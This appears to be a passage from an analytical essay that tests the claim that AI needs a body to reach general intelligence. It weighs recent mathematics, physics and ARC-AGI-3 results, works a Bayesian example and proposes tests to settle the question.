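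Without hints, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems when it could search the web, at an average cost of under $3 each, and 46 when it could not. Chandra and colleagues at first thought several more of its answers were wrong, but in each case the expert found a subtle mistake in the original solution, and the model's answer was right. The one problem it failed with web access was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and no other model solved it either.

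These calculations had known methods and a definite answer, and the agents seem to have memorised much of the literature, so the result is limited as evidence of originality. It still counts against a strong form of the training-data claim, because people have evidently written down enough for a model to calculate how the physical world behaves.

Chandra and colleagues also report that the agents were not good at changing direction when a problem proved too hard, whereas a good physicist finds a simpler problem that is just as interesting. When asked for new problems, the agents dwelt on details that a person might find dull. These impressions, which Chandra and colleagues could not quantify, match METR's experience with the evaluations that models designed.

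To compare the embodiment explanation with its strongest rival, we can sort tasks by whether they concern the physical world and by how easily a system can practise them and check the results.

| | Easy to practise and check | Hard to practise and check |
|---|---|---|
| Little to do with the physical world | Proofs and puzzle games: strong | Choosing research problems and designing evaluations: weak |
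| About the physical world | Fluid calculations and walking learned in simulation: strong | Housework in unfamiliar homes: unreliable |

If the lack of a body were the main problem, AI should be strong in the top row and weak in the bottom row. Instead, the columns differ much more than the rows do. A handful of examples can't prove the point, and someone else might choose different ones. But supporters of the embodiment explanation still need to explain why AI is weak at choosing research problems and strong at fluid dynamics, which the rival explanation already accounts for.

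GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He adds that "we thought those days were behind us". If earlier models were better at this, the lack of a body can't explain Astra's failures, because those models had no bodies either.

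### ARC-AGI-3: interaction without a body

ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of the developmental claim than a proof is, because an agent has to learn each game by playing it. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do or how to win, so it has to experiment, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan a route to it. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them had finished every level.

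The test therefore includes the cycle of acting, seeing the result and adjusting that supporters of embodiment consider important, but the agent has no body to control and senses only coloured squares. The designers wanted to test reasoning instead of reflexes, so the games pause until the agent moves and have few controls. They are the kind of consistent digital environment in which Ma and Narayanan thought an agent could learn about causes.

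The games draw on some knowledge that people might acquire through their bodies, such as that objects persist when hidden and that some things fall, bounce or pursue goals. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and avoided resemblance to existing games.

An agent's score on each level depends on how efficiently it finishes. If *h* is the number of moves in the human baseline, taken from one of the better players, and *a* is the agent's number, the score is

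(*h* / *a*)²,

up to a limit slightly above 1. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, an agent that finished only the first level, in three times as many moves as the baseline, would score (1/15) × (1/9), or about 0.7%. An agent that finished every level in a fifth more moves than the baseline would score about 69%.

In March 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark's designers already had evidence of a problem other than the lack of a body, although the low score also fits the view that AI can't learn from experience without one. With a set of aids built by outside researchers, the same model went from 0% to 97.1% on one game, so it could evidently see the grid and use the controls. The aids did not reliably help on other games, and on one of them the model scored 0% with or without them.

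In July, OpenAI found that much of its model's difficulty with the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark came from forgetting. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that one setting let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning between moves, and the other compressed long records to fit its context window. With both on, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first, although OpenAI had given it no new senses or physical experience.

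Scores then rose very quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the September model scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in the adapted one, and used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. The model kept notes in its own shorthand, recording the rules of each game and the state of the board. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard set-up, where a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 100% in the adapted set-up, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning. The 30-point difference again comes from memory. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%.

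Much smaller systems have also done well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an openly available model that ran on one graphics card without internet access. It tested guesses about each game in short bursts of moves and saved the confirmed rules in files. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a different team won on the private games with 72.56%. These scores and OpenAI's come from different sets of games, so we can't use them to rank the systems.

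The scores may be weaker evidence of general ability than they appear, because labs could have trained models on generated games that resemble ARC-AGI-3. The test's designers believe that labs had already, perhaps unintentionally, trained models on large numbers of puzzles like those in the two earlier ARC tests. In one check, a Gemini model used those tests' colour code correctly without being told it. Even if labs did the same for ARC-AGI-3, success on it would still count against the developmental claim, because the practice would also have taken place without a body.

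Gary Marcus accepts that the result is impressive but denies that it proves AGI has arrived. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he expects the model to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks and to do best where a computer can check the answer. This prediction is probably right, and it concerns the feedback a task provides rather than whether the model has a body.

### A worked example with probabilities

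We can combine these pieces of evidence using Bayes' rule. We multiply each explanation's starting probability by the probability of the evidence if that explanation is true, then rescale the results to add up to 100%. Evidence that is equally likely under every explanation does not change the probabilities.

All the numbers below are illustrative. Each row is a different explanation of what mainly holds AGI up, and each starts with a probability of 20%. "Something else" covers explanations such as a lack of continual learning. The three middle columns give the probability someone might have assigned to each event at the start of 2024 if that row's explanation were true.

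| What mainly holds AGI up | Start | No AGI by the end of 2025 | Research-level mathematics without a body by the end of 2026 | Robots still far behind at the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mind always needs a body (necessity) | 20% | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 2% |
| A mind must learn through a body (developmental) | 20% | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 6% |
| Text lacks physical information (training-data) | 20% | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.9 | 30% |
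| AGI includes physical work (definitional) | 20% | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.9 | 40% |
| Something else | 20% | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 22% |

Elon Musk's deadline for AI smarter than any human passed at the end of 2025, but the miss barely helps us choose among the five explanations in the table. It was very likely under all of them, so each stays at about 20%. People who cite a missed forecast as evidence that AI needs a body overlook how likely the miss was under the other explanations.

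Mathematics has a much larger effect. The highest figure in that column is only 0.20, because hardly anyone expected such results so soon, whatever they thought about bodies. But the size of the update depends on the ratio between the rows, and the result was ten times as likely if something else is delaying AGI as it was under the necessity claim. The probability of the necessity claim falls to 3%, and that of the developmental claim falls to 8%.

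Poor robot performance is then some evidence for the training-data and definitional claims. If the obstacle is missing physical information or physical work itself, robots should be doing badly. But under the other explanations, they might also be doing badly because of clumsy hands or expensive practice, which weakens the evidence.

The definitional claim ends with the highest probability mainly because it started at 20% in the example. Most of the lab leaders' definitions exclude physical work, so it should start much lower if the aim is to explain their forecasts. If it starts at 5% and "something else" starts at 35%, the definitional claim ends at 12% and "something else" ends highest, at 45%. The necessity claim ends at 2–3% in both cases.

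A supporter of the necessity claim would probably dispute the 0.02 figure. If mathematics has little to do with general intelligence, a system that proves theorems without a body is hardly more surprising if the claim is true than if it is false. Raising the figure to 0.15 gives the claim a probability of 15% instead of 2%. The weight of the evidence therefore depends on how general the abilities behind the proofs are.

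### What the defences save and what they give up

Marcus argues that current AI systems are not very general. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026), he points out that Alpöge guided the AI for months and the two relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of mathematics that many people had built over years. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. He likens the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, an amazing use of brute force that did not generalise to much else.

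He is right that a proof is not AGI. The comparison with Deep Blue is less convincing, because Deep Blue could not answer a question about physics. General-purpose agents like those that now do mathematics also solved Chandra and colleagues' problems without human guidance, across a wider range of subjects than any one physicist could cover. Alpöge said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Mowshowitz reports. Sceptics have also been wrong about mathematics. Todd recalls that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted this kind of progress, and that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

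On this defence, a body could still be necessary for general intelligence, since success in mathematics can't refute a claim about general intelligence. But the defence no longer explains AI's shortcomings by its lack of a body. Marcus argues that AI does better at mathematics than elsewhere because computers can check proofs. By that reasoning, a robot would struggle wherever nobody could check its work.

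The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that the word "proof" is wrong here because a proof should give people insight, which 17 million lines of code do not. They may be right about what mathematicians want, but the hypothesis is still true and a machine helped establish it, which is what matters for forecasting what AI can do.

Another defence is that language models' abilities could rest indirectly on human embodiment, because the models learned from people who had walked, fallen over and burned their fingers. Bakshi cites George Lakoff and Mark Johnson, who argue that people use metaphor to build abstract concepts from bodily experience. Mathematicians, for example, say that a function "approaches" a limit, as if it were walking towards a wall. A model that learns their language might acquire a concept that only creatures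 with bodies could have invented.

This could well be true, and no theorem that an AI proves could refute it. Someone who accepts it can still hold that intelligence on Earth began with bodies, but can't explain the delay in AGI by the lack of a body. If text can pass on what bodies contribute, labs have had that contribution since they first trained models on text.

A supporter of the embodiment explanation could reply that text conveys only part of what people learn through their bodies. This repeats the training-data claim, which implies that models should do worst where people write least. One reader of Benjamin Spiegel's essay in The Gradient suggested that the limit for current language models is roughly what a person could do in a sealed box with only text on a screen. The reader meant this as a low limit, but a mathematician in the box could still prove theorems and a lawyer could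 still check contracts, so it is high enough to meet several of the lab leaders' definitions of general intelligence.

Borrowing also explains some successes better than others. A model had less to copy in ARC-AGI-3, though it could have learned from text and images that things fall and bounce. Programs that learned chess and Go by trial and error borrowed even less, but they were good only at those games.

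The last defence of the embodiment explanation is that AGI must include physical work. Spiegel takes this view, and he thinks today's approach will not produce that ability or social coordination. Robots are clearly still unreliable, so AGI in this sense has not arrived. But this defence does not show that thinking requires a body, so it cannot explain why most of the forecasts in question, which were about thinking, have run late.

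Even this kind of delay may not last, because general-purpose models are improving at robotics too. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41% on Ember-0, a robotics benchmark on which the previous best was 20%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the model a score of 79 on a preliminary test of how well language models understand, plan and act in the real world. Artificial Analysis is already adding harder tasks. Neither score shows that a robot could do a plumber's job.

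### Observations that would separate the remaining explanations

The serious explanations now are that text lacks some physical information, that AI gets too little feedback on work that is hard to check, and that it can't retain what it learns on the job. A weak form of the developmental claim, that acting in the physical world improves thinking but isn't essential to it, also survives. Bakshi sets a good example by attaching a family of benchmarks and a condition for failure to each of his five predictions. The thresholds below are suggestions, and other reasonable people would set them differently, but someone needs to fix them in advance and outsiders need to do the grading. The deadline for all five tests could be the end of 2029.

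| Observation | Resolution criterion | What it would favour |
|---|---|---|
| Physical experience improves desk work | A model with a million hours of robot experience beats an otherwise identical one by five percentage points on 500 new desk tasks | The developmental or training-data claim |
| Models lack undocumented physical knowledge | On 500 new questions that experimenters settle by trying things out, software-only models score ten points below people, while matching them on other reasoning | The training-data claim |
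| Software-only AI learns to choose good research problems | Experts who don't know the source rate 100 of its proposals at least as highly as 100 by experienced researchers | The feedback explanation |
| Lasting learning closes the gap with employees | Over six months in the same job, an agent whose weights keep changing improves as much as newly hired people do, while one with fixed weights does not | The continual-learning explanation |
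| Desk work falls before housework | One system beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, while no robot completes 90% of common chores in unfamiliar homes | The view that physical work delays AGI only by definition |

The first test needs an extra step, which could be modeled on Held and Hein's kitten experiment, to distinguish the developmental claim from the training-data claim. One model would learn by controlling robots, and a second would learn from recordings of everything the first had sensed and done. A third would train on ordinary data with the same amount of extra computation. If the first model did best at desk work, acting would matter in itself. If the first two did equally well and both beat the third, the recorded information would be enough. If all three did equally well, neither claim would explain much outside robotics.

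Forecasters can settle the definitional claim for their own forecasts without an experiment by stating, when they name a date, whether a system that can't clear a table would count as general intelligence.
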